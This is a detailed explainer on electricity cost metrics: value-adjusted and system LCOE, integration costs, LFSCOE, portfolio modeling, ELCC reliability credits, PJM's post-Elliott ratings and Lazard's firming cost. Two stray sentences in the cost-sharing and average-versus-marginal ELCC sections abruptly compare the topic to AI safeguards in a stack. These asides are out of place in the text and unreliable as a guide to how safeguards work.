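The energy value is the average price a plant earns in the hours when it runs. The capacity value reflects how much of its capacity is available on demand, and the flexibility value reflects services such as reserve power and keeping the grid's frequency steady. A below-average score on any of these raises the plant's adjusted cost, and an above-average score lowers it.

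Joskow's numbers can be used to calculate the energy term. Demand in his example is twice as high at peak as off-peak, and the average megawatt-hour sold on the grid earns $65.5. The wind plant that runs only off-peak earns $40, which is $25.5 below average, and adding that to its levelized cost gives an adjusted cost of $82.6. The dispatchable plant earns $59.0 and has an adjusted cost of $64.5. Wind is $1 cheaper by levelized cost but $18 more expensive by adjusted cost, and that $18 is also the difference between the two plants' profits per megawatt-hour. If the wind plant runs only at peak, its adjusted cost is $32.6.

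A single number is easy to rank, but $82.6 is not a price anyone pays. The figure combines a cost with a comparison to the rest of the grid, so it can change because other plants have changed. *Projected Costs of Generating Electricity 2020* (2020), published jointly by the IEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency, sensibly printed VALCOE alongside the ordinary LCOE.

The International Flame Research Foundation, which studies combustion, observed in *VALCOE cost comparison method may favour hydrocarbon-fired power generation* that all three adjustments usually help plants that burn fossil fuels. That isn't a flaw if the grid needs what those plants provide, but it would be if the IEA's model overpriced flexibility, which an outsider would find hard to check.

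VALCOE shares this problem with LACE. IEAGHG's *Beyond LCOE*, from a research program on carbon capture, found that the alternatives to LCOE are variously complex to compute, data-intensive or opaque, and that none has emerged as the clear replacement. Estimating value also requires forecasting what everyone else will build.

One of Hirth's results shows how much that forecast matters. In his long-run model, raising the carbon price from €20 to €100 per ton reduced wind's income at wind shares above 5%, even though it made fossil power more expensive. Investors responded to the higher carbon price by building nuclear plants with low running costs, which then set low prices in windy hours. When he ruled out new nuclear plants and carbon capture but kept the wind farms' own costs the same, wind could competitively provide more than 30% of supply without subsidies.

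### Storage and flexible demand

How far the value falls depends on how hard it is to move electricity, or the use of it, from one hour to another. In Joskow's example, storage that shifted all the wind plant's output from off-peak to peak hours would raise the plant's revenue from $105,120 to $236,520, before subtracting the cost of the storage and the energy lost in it.

Hirth tested a more modest change, comparing a system with no pumped hydroelectric storage to one with twice the existing amount. At a 15% share, solar's value factor was five points higher with the storage in the medium term and nine points higher in the long term. At a 30% share, wind's value factor was only one point higher in the medium term and five points higher in the long term. Pumped storage usually fills up in six to eight hours, which suits the sun's daily cycle, but windy and calm spells last longer. When solar's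 share was small, though, storage lowered its value by reducing the high midday prices that solar farms had been earning.

Making other power plants more flexible raised wind's value much more. Many European plants supply heat to buildings as well as electricity, so they keep running when the wind is strong and power is cheap. In Hirth's model, letting them follow the electricity price raised wind's value factor by more than ten points when wind's market share was high. Removing all constraints on conventional plants raised wind's value by 40%, though he called that a drastic assumption.

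Batteries have become much more important since then. PV Tech's *Solar PV and storage cost declines drive rapid fall in ‘firm LCOE’* describes the Al Dhafra project in the United Arab Emirates, which IRENA uses as an example. The project will combine 5.2 gigawatts of solar panels with 19 gigawatt-hours of batteries to deliver a steady gigawatt, at an estimated $70 per megawatt-hour. Steady output has a value factor of 1, twice that of German solar in 2025. But the Emirates are sunny all year, and batteries that store power from noon until midnight can't store German solar power from July until January.

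EIA puts solar with a four-hour battery at $94 per megawatt-hour, compared with $58 for solar alone, so the battery is worth adding only if it raises average revenue by more than $36 per megawatt-hour. Charging batteries at noon raises the noon price a little, which helps solar farms without batteries. Charging electric cars at noon has the same effect. Batteries also lower the evening price when they discharge, so each new battery reduces the price difference from which the next one can profit.

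## Adding the costs a plant causes elsewhere on the grid

Joskow and Hirth judged a power plant partly by what its electricity earns. Grid engineers have usually approached the same problem from the other side, by asking how much more everyone else has to spend once the plant is there. Ueckerdt, Hirth and colleagues (2013), in *System LCOE*, connected the two approaches. Their measure adds an integration cost to a plant's own cost:

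System LCOE = LCOE + Δ

Here Δ is the integration cost per megawatt-hour of adding a little more wind or solar power.

Defining that cost is harder than it sounds. New wind farms save fuel, so the rest of the system costs less with them than without them, and a simple comparison of the two totals shows a saving. Ueckerdt and colleagues ask instead whether spending on the rest of the system falls as fast as its output does:

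Total integration cost = C_rest − (E_rest / E_total) × C₀

C_rest is the yearly cost of everything on the grid except the wind and solar farms, and E_rest is the electricity that the other plants still have to supply. E_total is total demand, and C₀ is the cost of meeting it without wind or solar. If wind farms supplied 40% of demand and the cost of everything else fell by 40%, the integration cost would be zero. Δ is how much the total integration cost rises with one more megawatt-hour of wind or solar.

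Hirth, Ueckerdt and Edenhofer, in *Integration Costs Revisited* (2015), provide numbers to try this on. They scaled up the output of Germany's wind and solar farms in 2010 and worked out how many thermal plants, which run on fuel or nuclear heat, the country would still have needed:

| Share of wind and solar | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal capacity (gigawatts) | 80 | 74 | 73 | 73 | 72 |
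| Thermal output (terawatt-hours) | 489 | 440 | 391 | 342 | 293 |
| Capacity factor of thermal plants | 70% | 68% | 61% | 54% | 47% |
| Capital cost per thermal megawatt-hour | €33 | €34 | €38 | €42 | €49 |

The last row assumes that a kilowatt of thermal capacity costs €200 a year in capital, roughly the figure for a coal plant. When wind and solar supply 40% of the electricity, thermal plants produce 40% less, but the country can close only 10% of them because some winter evenings are both dark and still. Their capital cost falls from €16.0 billion a year to €14.4 billion, whereas a 40% cut would have brought it to €9.6 billion. The difference of €4.8 billion, divided by 196 terawatt-hours of wind and solar power, is about €25 per megawatt-hour.

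That figure is an average. For the step from 30% to 40% alone, Hirth and colleagues calculate a cost of €51 per additional megawatt-hour. About €12 of that comes from electricity wasted when wind and solar farms produce more than people are using.

### Profile, balancing and grid costs

Ueckerdt and colleagues split integration cost into three parts. One part, profile costs, comes from the timing of a plant's output. The underused thermal plants above are the main example, and the wasted surplus is another.

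Balancing costs come from forecast errors. If a grid operator expects 10 gigawatts of wind tomorrow and gets 8, other plants have to raise their output at short notice. Hirth and colleagues priced the errors in German wind forecasts over three years at €1.7 to €2.5 per megawatt-hour of wind.

A plant's grid cost depends on its location. Developers plan to build many of Sweden's new wind farms in the north, where electricity sells for €0.5 to €1.1 per megawatt-hour less than the system-wide price. Hirth and colleagues estimate a grid cost of around €5 per megawatt-hour once they include the regional fees that generators pay to use the grid. A study they cite found a slightly negative grid cost in Texas, because prices in the windy west of the state were above average.

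Ueckerdt and colleagues built a simple model with German demand and weather from 2011 to see how the total grows. For each share of wind, it selects the cheapest mix of five kinds of dispatchable plant. Wind power in the model costs €60 per megawatt-hour. They took the balancing and grid costs from other studies.

The integration cost of wind starts slightly below zero, because the first wind farms replace some other capacity. Above a share of about 20%, it is similar to the cost of the wind farms themselves, and at 40% it reaches €60, so the System LCOE of wind is twice its LCOE. Most of this is profile cost, which is about €30 at a 30% share, compared with about €5 for balancing. Grid costs rise to about €13 at the highest shares.

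For solar, the model covers only profile costs. At a share of around 5% they are a little lower than for wind, because the sun shines when demand is high. At higher shares they rise faster than wind's. Surpluses start to matter at a share of about 15% for solar and 25% for wind. If a fifth of a new solar farm's output is surplus, the farm must recover its whole cost from the other four fifths, which adds €30 to the €120 that Ueckerdt and colleagues assumed for solar at the time. More panels also don't help meet Germany's highest demand, which comes on winter evenings.

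These estimates are probably too high because the model lets the mix of dispatchable plants change but doesn't allow for added storage or trade with neighboring grids. Ueckerdt and colleagues therefore call their profile costs an upper limit. Two years later, Hirth and colleagues reviewed more than 100 studies, about half of which had usable numbers. They estimated that integrating wind costs €25 to €35 per megawatt-hour when wind supplies 30% to 40% of electricity, including €15 to €25 of profile costs, if the average electricity price is €70 per megawatt-hour.

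German prices allow a rough check. In 2025, when wind supplied 30% of electricity, onshore wind earned about €15 less per megawatt-hour than the average price of €89 over all hours. That gap is at the bottom of the range, even though electricity was more expensive than the review assumed. The gap for solar was €44, although solar supplied only 17% of electricity.

Profile costs dominate because wind saves fuel but replaces few plants. In the studies that Hirth and colleagues reviewed, each additional percentage point of wind raises profile costs by about €0.5 per megawatt-hour and balancing costs by only €0.06. Many earlier integration studies nevertheless left out most profile costs, perhaps because nobody gets a bill for them. Unlike the expense of a new power line, a profile cost is money that isn't saved because a gas plant has to stay open. The wear from starting and stopping thermal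 plants gets more attention but costs much less. At a 40% share of wind and solar, the average plant would start and stop 60% more often, which Hirth and colleagues estimate would add about €3.

Integration costs are also higher in the short run than in the long run. In the model by Ueckerdt and colleagues, a nuclear plant costs €4,500 per kilowatt to build and a simple gas turbine costs €600, so an idle reactor wastes far more capital than an idle turbine. When wind farms are built quickly, owners have already paid for their reactors. Over decades, companies can replace worn-out plants with ones that are cheap to leave idle. In the German example, plants that run almost all year supply three quarters of the electricity when there is no wind or solar, and virtually none when wind and solar supply 40%.

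Models that keep the existing plants give profile costs about 50% higher than models that let the mix adapt. Some of the cost remains even after the mix adapts, because electricity from a plant that rarely runs is expensive. Hirth and colleagues put it at about €60 per megawatt-hour from plants that run around the clock and about €400 from those that run only at the highest peaks. They also warn against charging all of the short-run cost to wind and solar, since part of it arises because the existing plants suited a different system.

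### Why cost and value give the same answer

Integration cost and lost revenue are two ways of counting the same money. In a perfect market, a new megawatt-hour of wind earns exactly what it saves the rest of the system. Hirth and colleagues therefore define integration cost as the average price of electricity, P, minus the price that wind earns, v:

System LCOE = LCOE + (P − v)

They calculate P by weighting each hour by demand. In Joskow's example, the wind plant that runs only off-peak has an integration cost of $25.5 and a System LCOE of $82.6, the same as its value-adjusted LCOE.

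A plant is worth adding if its System LCOE is below P, which is $65.5 here, and the wind plant's is $17.1 too high. Someone using the value approach would compare the plant's LCOE of $57.1 with its revenue of $40 and find the same $17.1 gap. The two tests always agree because LCOE + P − v is less than P exactly when LCOE is less than v.

P could therefore be any reference price. If it were the simple average over all hours, $57.1, the wind plant's integration cost would fall to $17.1 and its System LCOE to $74.2, which is still $17.1 too high. Joskow's dispatchable plant, which earns $59.0, has an integration cost of $6.5 with the first reference price and an integration benefit of $1.9 with the simple average. Hirth and colleagues acknowledge that changing the reference price changes the integration cost but not the best amount of wind to build. An integration cost quoted without its reference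 price therefore can't show whether a plant is worth building.

The agreement between cost and value also depends on markets being competitive and complete, with prices that include the cost of pollution. Real markets don't fully meet these conditions. Many countries have one electricity price for a large area, so a wind farm's revenue doesn't reflect the cost of the power lines it needs. Some subsidies pay a fixed price at every hour, which passes the integration cost on to customers or taxpayers. If fossil plants don't pay for their pollution, market prices also understate what society saves when wind replaces them. An analyst can still calculate System LCOE from a model of the grid, but estimating it from market prices is riskier.

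### Why integration costs have no single owner

Some researchers doubted that anyone could isolate an integration cost. Milligan, Ela and colleagues (2011), in *Cost-Causation and Integration Cost Analysis for Variable Generation*, argued that the estimate depends on the baseline, the hypothetical grid without wind. If ordinary plants supply the missing energy, the comparison mostly measures the cost of their fuel. Analysts have therefore tried replacing the wind with a hypothetical source that supplies the same energy at a constant rate and at no cost. For 10,000 megawatts of wind capacity with a capacity factor of 35%, that source would supply 3,500 megawatts.

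A constant supply probably delivers more electricity than wind farms in summer and at peak hours, when prices are high. Part of the measured difference then comes from when the electricity arrives, rather than from coping with variable output. In one comparison, Milligan and colleagues used a stand-in that was constant within each day and found that this difference in timing overstated the integration cost by $1.06 per megawatt-hour.

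Ueckerdt and colleagues count the same difference as a real cost, part of the profile cost, while Milligan and colleagues treat it as a measurement error. Counting it makes sense when someone is deciding what to build, because electricity generated at the wrong time is worth less. Including it in a fee for reserve power makes less sense, because a wind farm that sells at market prices has already lost that money through lower revenue.

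The existing plants matter as much as the baseline. At a 20% share, balancing wind costs €2 to €4 per megawatt-hour in grids that rely on thermal plants and less than €1 in grids with plenty of hydroelectric power, even if the turbines are identical. Hirth and colleagues concede that, strictly speaking, wind and solar don't cause integration costs, which come from how they interact with the rest of the system. If a reactor that can't easily turn down and a solar farm together produce too much power at noon, removing either one would solve the problem.

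Conventional plants impose costs on each other too. *Wind Integration Cost and Cost-Causation* (Milligan, Kirby and colleagues, 2013) points out that a new plant meant to run around the clock makes older plants run fewer hours and start more often. Studies count this cost against wind but not against a new coal or nuclear plant. Some dams have to run water through their turbines to protect fish, and the unwanted power can force other plants to shut down. Gas plants can fail together, as they did in Texas and the Southwest in February 2011, when extreme weather caused gas shortages and grid operators had to cut off customers.

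The amounts differ by technology, though. *Levelized full system costs of electric*, a post on an investors' forum, quotes an older OECD estimate of grid costs in the United States at a 30% share: $1.67 per megawatt-hour for nuclear, $1.03 for coal, $14.31 for onshore wind and $18.87 for solar.

Some costs also depend on the order in which plants are built. Grid operators keep reserves in case a plant suddenly fails, and they typically base the amount on the largest plant. If the largest plant on a grid is 600 megawatts, the operator keeps 600 megawatts in reserve. Adding a 1,000-megawatt reactor then raises the reserve by 400 megawatts, but adding a second, identical reactor doesn't raise it further.

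Charging by order of arrival would make the first reactor pay for the whole increase and the second pay nothing. If each reactor were charged what the grid would save by closing it, neither would pay, because the other would still require the full reserve. Splitting the bill equally is a convention rather than a measurement, even if it seems fair. (AI safeguards raise the same problem when any of several could have blocked a request.) In practice, all users of the grid share the cost, which Milligan and colleagues describe as a subsidy from small generators to large ones.

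The same difficulty arises among identical wind farms. In the German example, integrating the first 10% of wind and solar costs €10 per megawatt-hour and integrating the fourth 10% costs €51, although the turbines may be the same model. Regulators can charge newcomers the full €51, charge everyone the average, or add the cost to customers' bills. NREL (2012) suggested either sharing integration costs broadly or charging generators by their performance, whatever their type.

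Someone deciding whether to build the next plant can avoid this dispute by comparing the total cost of the system with and without the plant, given everything else that will be on the grid. The costs have to be divided up only to send out bills or rank technologies.

### Asking one source to supply everything

In *Levelized Full System Costs of Electricity* (2022), Robert Idel tried to keep the ranking of sources without having to divide shared costs among them. His measure, LFSCOE, is the cost per megawatt-hour of supplying an entire market from one source plus storage. The system has no other plants, so all its costs can be assigned to that source. Idel used hourly data from Germany and Texas to find the cheapest combination of generating capacity and storage for each source.

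The forum post quotes very high results for solar: $1,548 per megawatt-hour in Germany and $413 in Texas. If Germany ran only on solar power, it would have to store summer electricity for winter, or build enough panels to get through December and waste most of their output in June.

LCOE describes a plant too small to affect the grid, while LFSCOE describes a technology that has replaced the whole grid, which nobody plans to do in a real country. Most real decisions fall between the two. A source that would be a very poor choice on its own can still belong in the cheapest system, so LFSCOE overstates the cost of solar, whereas LCOE understates it.

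Idel recognized part of the problem and added LFSCOE-95, a version in which the source has to meet only 95% of demand. *Exceeding LCOE* (Juszczak 2024), a working paper from the Polish Economic Institute, reports a result of up to $224 per megawatt-hour for a mix of solar and wind. That is still more than Idel's figures for nuclear or biomass. But LFSCOE-95 still assumes that wind, solar and storage have to meet nearly all demand, so it is of little use for estimating costs on a grid where they meet half.

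The choice of companions can matter more than the source itself. Grimm, Oechsle and Zoettl (2024) calculated the cost of covering a given pattern of demand with wind and solar plus various kinds of support. Juszczak reports their results in euros per megawatt-hour:

| Source | LCOE | With batteries and gas plants | With batteries only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | 40.7 | 90.6 | – |
| Solar | 20.6 | 100.4 | – |
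| Wind and solar together | – | 80.1 | 210.7 |

Solar has half the LCOE of wind, but it costs more than wind when each has to meet demand with help from batteries and gas. Combining solar and wind is cheaper than using either alone, because wind farms keep producing at night and in winter. If batteries have to fill every gap, the cost of the combination more than doubles. If hydrogen is available as well as batteries and gas, the cost falls to €70.8. The cost of relying on the same two weather-dependent sources therefore depends on what else the grid may use, and a "full cost of renewables" means little without a list of those other resources.

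### Comparing whole systems

Milligan and colleagues recommended comparing the total costs of complete portfolios, meaning all the plants on a grid, instead of assigning a system cost to each technology. An analyst specifies demand in every hour and how reliable the supply must be, then models the cost of each portfolio's fuel, construction, storage and power lines. Dividing the total cost by the electricity delivered gives an average cost per unit for the whole system. The analyst can then rerun the model with more wind or another reactor and see how that average changes.

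In *SLCOE* (2026), Lund, Thellufsen and colleagues first calculated the cost of supplying all of Denmark's electricity from each technology alone, as Idel had done, and then used a model to find the cheapest mix. In a grid like today's, every technology, including nuclear power, had system costs when it was the only source. Enough reactors to meet peak demand would be partly idle the rest of the time, which is expensive.

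The cheapest mix got 66% of its electricity from offshore wind, 26% from gas and 8% from solar. When Lund and colleagues required the system to be climate neutral and limited its use of biomass, the shares became 84% offshore wind, 3% gas and 13% solar. Both mixes included solar, although a planner who ranked technologies by their stand-alone system costs might have rejected it because its system costs were substantial.

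They then modeled a Denmark that had also electrified its heating, transport and industry. Demand for electricity was about two and a half times as high, but much of it was flexible. Cars could charge when it was windy, and factories could make hydrogen from surplus power and store it. System costs fell sharply for all the technologies. Supplying this Denmark from solar alone would still take 150 gigawatts of panels, compared with 25 gigawatts of capacity in the cheapest mix. The all-solar system would need many more power lines, so transmission would cost €18 per megawatt-hour more than in a nuclear system, compared with €5.4 more for the cheapest mix.

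Lund and colleagues think Ueckerdt and colleagues probably overestimated integration costs, mainly because the 2013 model left out these other parts of the energy system. They also question whether it makes sense to charge a wind farm for other plants' losses. The first objection is persuasive for a country that electrifies its heating and transport, but less so for a wind farm that opens before then.

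Portfolio models have weaknesses too. The main Danish results assume that offshore wind will cost $35 per megawatt-hour in 2050, less than half of IRENA's latest worldwide average of $78. In the least favorable test, offshore wind costs €53, and wind and solar still beat nuclear power. But Lund and colleagues didn't test how the results vary between good and bad years for wind and sun, which matters a great deal for a system that gets 97% of its electricity from weather-dependent sources.

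The recent estimates for round-the-clock solar power use a method between Idel's and a portfolio model. Ember's figure for Las Vegas in 2025 was $104 per megawatt-hour, and IRENA's for the Al Dhafra project in the United Arab Emirates was $70. Both combine one source with storage, as Idel does, but their results are a small fraction of his for Germany.

The difference comes largely from where the solar farms are and what demand they have to meet. Las Vegas and the Emirates are sunny in winter, so the batteries mainly have to last the night. Both estimates are also for supplying a constant gigawatt rather than a country's changing demand. In Joskow's example, a plant with constant output would still have an integration cost of $8.4 per megawatt-hour, because demand is higher when prices are high.

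Ember also allowed the supply to fall short in 3% of hours, or about 260 hours a year. Results from Grimm and colleagues suggest that filling those hours with more batteries could be very expensive. Cembalest added a gas plant instead, which raised the cost by only $4 under mostly Ember's assumptions. The plant would produce little electricity over the year, but without it customers would have no power in those 260 hours.

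## How grids credit a plant for reliability

Grid operators value every plant partly by what it can deliver in the worst hours of the year, as Cembalest did with his backup gas plant. They need enough capacity for those hours, but any one plant might not be working then. Many operators measure a plant's contribution with effective load carrying capability (ELCC), the share of its rated capacity that counts toward grid reliability, given everything else on the grid.

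### Calculating the credit

The calculation needs a reliability target, usually a shortfall on one day in ten years, or 0.1 days a year. A shortfall means the plants can't meet demand and the operator has to cut off some customers. Because the target counts days, a shortfall that cuts power to one town for an hour counts as much as one that cuts power to half a state for a whole day.

An analyst finds a plant's ELCC in five steps:

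1. Simulate the grid without the new plant, hour by hour, across many years of weather, with plants breaking down as they have in the past. Count the days with a shortfall.
2. Raise or lower demand until shortfalls occur on 0.1 days a year.
3. Add the new plant and run the simulation again. Shortfalls become rarer.
4. Add the same amount of demand to every hour until shortfalls are back at 0.1 days a year.
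5. Divide the added demand by the plant's rated capacity.

If a 100-megawatt solar farm lets the grid serve 17 megawatts of extra demand at the original reliability, its ELCC is 17%.

PJM, the largest US grid operator, uses a variant of this method, described in its *Preliminary ELCC Class Ratings for Period 2028/2029 through 2042/2043* (2026). PJM first adjusts demand to reach the 0.1-day target. It then adds a little capacity of one type and measures the drop in unserved energy, the megawatt-hours that customers want but don't get. The rating is that drop divided by the drop from an equal amount of "perfect capacity", an imaginary plant that never fails. Unserved energy reflects how deep and how long the shortfalls are, which a count of days does not.

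### Average and marginal credit

A technology's average ELCC is the reliability contribution of all its plants together, divided by their total capacity. It can differ greatly from the marginal ELCC, which is the share of one more plant's capacity that counts toward reliability.

Suppose a grid runs short of power only at 5 p.m. and 8 p.m. on hot days. Demand is 100 gigawatts at 5 p.m., when solar farms run at half their capacity, and 96 gigawatts at 8 p.m., after sunset. The first 8 gigawatts of solar panels reduce what other plants must supply at 5 p.m. from 100 to 96 gigawatts, so they have an ELCC of 50%. After that, more panels don't help, because other plants must still supply 96 gigawatts at 8 p.m. With 16 gigawatts of solar, the average ELCC is 25% and the marginal ELCC is zero.

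A grid operator that credits all solar panels with their average contribution to reliability will pay for new panels that add nothing to it. Marginal credit avoids this, but it leaves the owners of existing panels with no payment, although the grid would be 4 gigawatts short without them. Marginal credit is the better guide when deciding what to build next or whether to add a safeguard to a stack.

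Batteries complicate the calculation because solar panels and a battery can add more together than they do separately. In the earlier example, when the grid has 8 gigawatts of solar, other plants must supply 96 gigawatts at both 5 p.m. and 8 p.m. Adding 2 gigawatts of solar alone adds nothing. A battery that can deliver one gigawatt for one hour must split its charge between the two times, so alone it adds half a gigawatt. With both additions, the panels cover 5 p.m., the battery saves its whole charge for 8 p.m., and the grid gains a full gigawatt. A marginal calculation credits the extra half gigawatt to whichever is added second.

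This effect appears in PJM's simulations of its grid. In a freeze lasting several days, batteries can run down on the first day, and there may be no spare power overnight to recharge them. A plant that runs from 2 a.m. to 5 a.m. then helps both overnight and the next day, because it also charges the batteries. In the first years of PJM's outlook, more than 80% of the benefit of perfect capacity comes from what it generates during shortfalls. That share falls sharply in later years, as the grid depends more on batteries and has more winter days when energy runs short.

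The batteries' own ratings fall over the same period. Cold spells last for many hours, and one battery can't recharge another when the whole grid is short of energy.

Wind's reliability rating also falls as a grid adds more of it, but for a different reason. Wind farms in the PJM area performed well on January 7, 2014, a very cold day, and less well on January 8. When the grid has few wind farms, it risks shortfalls on days like January 7, and wind power helps prevent them. As PJM adds more wind, those days become safe, and the remaining risk shifts to days like January 8. The turbines work as well as before, but their rating drops because wind can't prevent the shortfalls that remain.

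### When gas plants fail together

Conventional plants break down too, and grid operators usually credited them by deducting each plant's own breakdown rate. This works if plants fail independently. Out of 200 gas plants that each have a 10% chance of being out of service, about 20 will be out on a typical day, and the chance of losing 60 at once is practically zero. But if severe cold raises every plant's chance of failure to 30%, the operator should expect to lose 60.

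Something like this happened in Texas in February 2021. NERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Report* gives the findings of a joint inquiry by NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). For more than two days, an average of 34,000 megawatts of generating capacity was unavailable in the area run by the Texas grid operator, ERCOT. That was nearly half of ERCOT's record winter demand. At the worst point, ERCOT had to cut off 20,000 megawatts of demand. More than 4.5 million people lost power, and at least 210 died.

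Across Texas and the neighboring states that the storm hit, 1,045 generating units failed or lost output. Gas plants made up 58% of them and wind farms 27%. Freezing caused 44% of the failures and fuel problems 31%. Most of the fuel problems involved gas, because wells and processing plants had also frozen. Gas production in Texas, Oklahoma and Louisiana fell by more than half. The blackouts then worsened the shortage by cutting power to some of the facilities that supplied gas to power plants.

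Winter Storm Elliott hit a much larger area in December 2022. FERC and NERC's *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023) found that, at the worst moment, unplanned outages had taken 90,500 megawatts of capacity offline. This was 13% of the capacity that planners had expected that winter in the US part of the Eastern Interconnection, the grid that serves most of the eastern half of the country. Gas plants were 47% of the units that failed. Utilities in the Southeast cut off more than 5,400 megawatts of demand, the most in the Eastern Interconnection's history.

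Neighboring grids couldn't help each other much because the cold had reached them too. A Kentucky utility, LG&E/KU, imported 400 megawatts from PJM until PJM's own plants began to fail. It then turned to the Tennessee Valley Authority, which soon ran short as well, so LG&E/KU cut off some of its own customers. Jim Robb, the head of NERC, said in a press release from FERC (2023) that New York City would very likely have had problems with its gas service if the weather hadn't warmed on Christmas Day.

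PJM kept its customers supplied but came close to failing. *Winter Storm Elliott Natural Gas Fuel Supply Issues* (Fitzpatrick, 2023) put its power plant outages at 46,124 megawatts at 7 a.m. on December 24. The trade publication Utility Dive reported that this was 24% of PJM's capacity and that gas plants accounted for about 70% of the outages. Companies that pay customers to use less power in an emergency had told PJM that they could cut demand by 7,400 megawatts that day, but they delivered 2,400.

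*An Analysis of PJM's Winter Storm Elliott Report* (2023), by the gas industry group NGSA, attributes 53% of the gas plant outages to equipment failures and 34% to lack of fuel. The distinction matters for deciding what to repair, but less for crediting the plants, since the cold probably caused both.

### PJM marks down fossil plants

Plants that had sold capacity to PJM and then fell short during Winter Storm Elliott delivered on average 27% of what they owed, according to PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Report Stakeholder Session* (2023). They faced $1.8 billion in penalties. PJM recommended examining whether a plant's credit should depend on its fuel arrangements, such as a guaranteed gas supply or oil stored on site.

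In October 2023 PJM proposed a new way of crediting plants, which FERC accepted in *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions Subject to Condition* (2024). PJM stopped using individual breakdown rates and adopted marginal ELCC for all power plants, according to Power Magazine's *PJM Capacity Market Reforms Shake Up Resource Accreditation*. The legal newsletter Troutman Energy Report says FERC agreed partly because the new method accounts for plants of every kind failing together in cold weather.

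The newest figures are in PJM's *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2029/2030 Base Residual Auction*. The table compares them with PJM's *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2026/2027 Base Residual Auction* and PJM's *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2028/2029 Base Residual Auction*:

| | 2026/27 | 2028/29 | 2029/30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 95% | 96% | 96% |
| Coal | 83% | 85% | 84% |
| Gas combined cycle | 74% | 78% | 75% |
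| Gas turbine | 60% | 67% | 59% |
| Gas turbine that can also burn oil | 78% | 79% | 76% |
| Four-hour battery | 50% | 59% | 57% |
| Onshore wind | 41% | 34% | 37% |
| Solar (panels that follow the sun) | 11% | 10% | 7% |

PJM now credits a simple gas turbine with only 59% of its capacity, about the same as a four-hour battery. Winter accounts for most of the reduction. In 2023, while still working on the change, PJM estimated that its fuel-burning and nuclear plants together should get credit for 95% of their capacity in summer and 78% in winter.

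These ratings affect how much owners earn in PJM's capacity auctions, where they receive a daily payment for each credited megawatt in return for promising to be available. At the 2028/29 price of $325 per megawatt-day, a 100-megawatt gas turbine earns about $7.9 million a year, and one that can switch to oil earns about $9.4 million. An owner can compare the extra $1.4 million with the cost of an oil tank, whereas a levelized cost would include the cost of the tank but not the extra revenue.

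A change in the ratings can also affect an auction more than new construction does. PJM (2026) reported that credited gas capacity rose by 5,639 megawatts in the July 2026 auction, mainly because of higher ratings, coal plants that had switched to gas, and plants that had not taken part in the previous auction. New plants and upgrades of all types added 525 megawatts. In the previous auction, programs that pay customers to cut their demand received credit for 7,299 megawatts, up from 5,531, although they offered about as much as before (PJM, 2025).

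Even so, the July auction left PJM about 6,800 megawatts short of the reserve it needs to meet the one-in-ten target, according to Power Magazine's *PJM's 2028/2029 Capacity Auction Falls Short of Reliability Standard*. The size of that shortfall depends on the ratings, so an error of a few percentage points in the ratings of gas plants would noticeably change it.

Errors of that size are quite possible. PJM's *Final ELCC Class Ratings for the 2026/2027 Delivery Year* gives gas turbines 63% and solar 13%, up from 60% and 11% in the auction for the same year. The ratings depend on forecasts of demand and of which plants will open or close, and PJM warns that its official ratings will probably differ from its long-range ones.

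The ratings also depend on the weather record. A few very cold days, including those in January 2014 and during Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022, strongly affect the results. PJM expects gas ratings to rise again later in its outlook, partly because the cold days that matter most by then are ones when gas plants happened to perform slightly better. If owners have protected their plants against the cold since Elliott, the record understates how reliable gas is now. The record would overstate gas's reliability in a storm worse than any it includes.

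### Lazard's firming cost

ELCC also gives a quick way to correct a levelized cost. Lazard multiplies the part of a plant's capacity that earns no credit by the price of reliable capacity. It then spreads the result over the plant's output:

Firming cost = [capacity × (1 − ELCC) × Net CONE × 12] ÷ [capacity × capacity factor × 8,760]

Grid operators publish the net cost of new entry (Net CONE), which is the monthly cost per kilowatt of a new reliable plant, minus what it would earn by selling energy. The formula expresses capacity in kilowatts in the numerator and in megawatts in the denominator.

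One megawatt of solar panels in Texas has an ELCC of 17%, so 830 kilowatts earn no credit. At the Texas price of $11.67 per kilowatt-month, backup for those 830 kilowatts costs about $116,000 a year. The panels have a capacity factor of 22% and generate 1,927 megawatt-hours a year, so the firming cost is about $60 per megawatt-hour. Lazard gets $62, presumably because it uses unrounded inputs. Adding that $62 to a levelized cost of $73 gives $135 per megawatt-hour.

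The table below shows Lazard's July 2026 results for solar in six US grids, with costs in dollars per megawatt-hour. The first column compares the capacity of the solar farms with each grid's peak demand.

| Grid | Solar capacity / peak demand | ELCC | Net CONE ($ per kW-month) | LCOE | Firming cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas (ERCOT) | 47% | 17% | 11.67 | 73 | 62 | 135 |
| PJM | 7% | 12% | 5.50 | 86 | 37 | 123 |
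| New York (NYISO) | 2% | 12% | 5.80 | 83 | 37 | 120 |
| Midwest and Gulf (MISO) | 23% | 39% | 6.49 | 86 | 30 | 115 |
| Central US (SPP) | 4% | 51% | 7.13 | 84 | 26 | 110 |
| California (CAISO) | 50% | 14% | 7.34 | 59 | 33 | 92 |

A plant's ELCC depends on how many similar plants the local grid already has and on when that grid runs short. SPP has little solar and credits it at 51%, while California has a great deal and credits it at 14%, which is consistent with saturation. But PJM also has little solar and credits it at only 12%. PJM's shortfalls mostly come in winter, often during long cold spells, when solar panels produce little.

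The operators' figures also differ in method and date. PJM's ratings are marginal, SPP's date from 2024, and California now checks whether plants can cover all 24 hours of the most demanding day in each month, so its 14% isn't strictly an ELCC.

Texas has the highest firming cost even though its solar ELCC is above California's. The main reason is its higher backup price, which is the full cost of a new plant, without the deduction for energy sales that PJM, MISO and New York make. If backup cost as much in Texas as in California, firming solar would cost $38 per megawatt-hour instead of $62. Texas has no capacity market, so nobody pays the $11.67.

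Batteries reduce the firming cost but don't always reduce the total. In Texas, adding half a megawatt of four-hour batteries for each megawatt of panels lowers the firming cost to $35 but raises the levelized cost from $73 to $115, for a total of $150. In California, the combination's ELCC of 41% is the average of the separate ratings for solar (14%) and batteries (96%), weighted by capacity, so it leaves out any benefit from using the two together.

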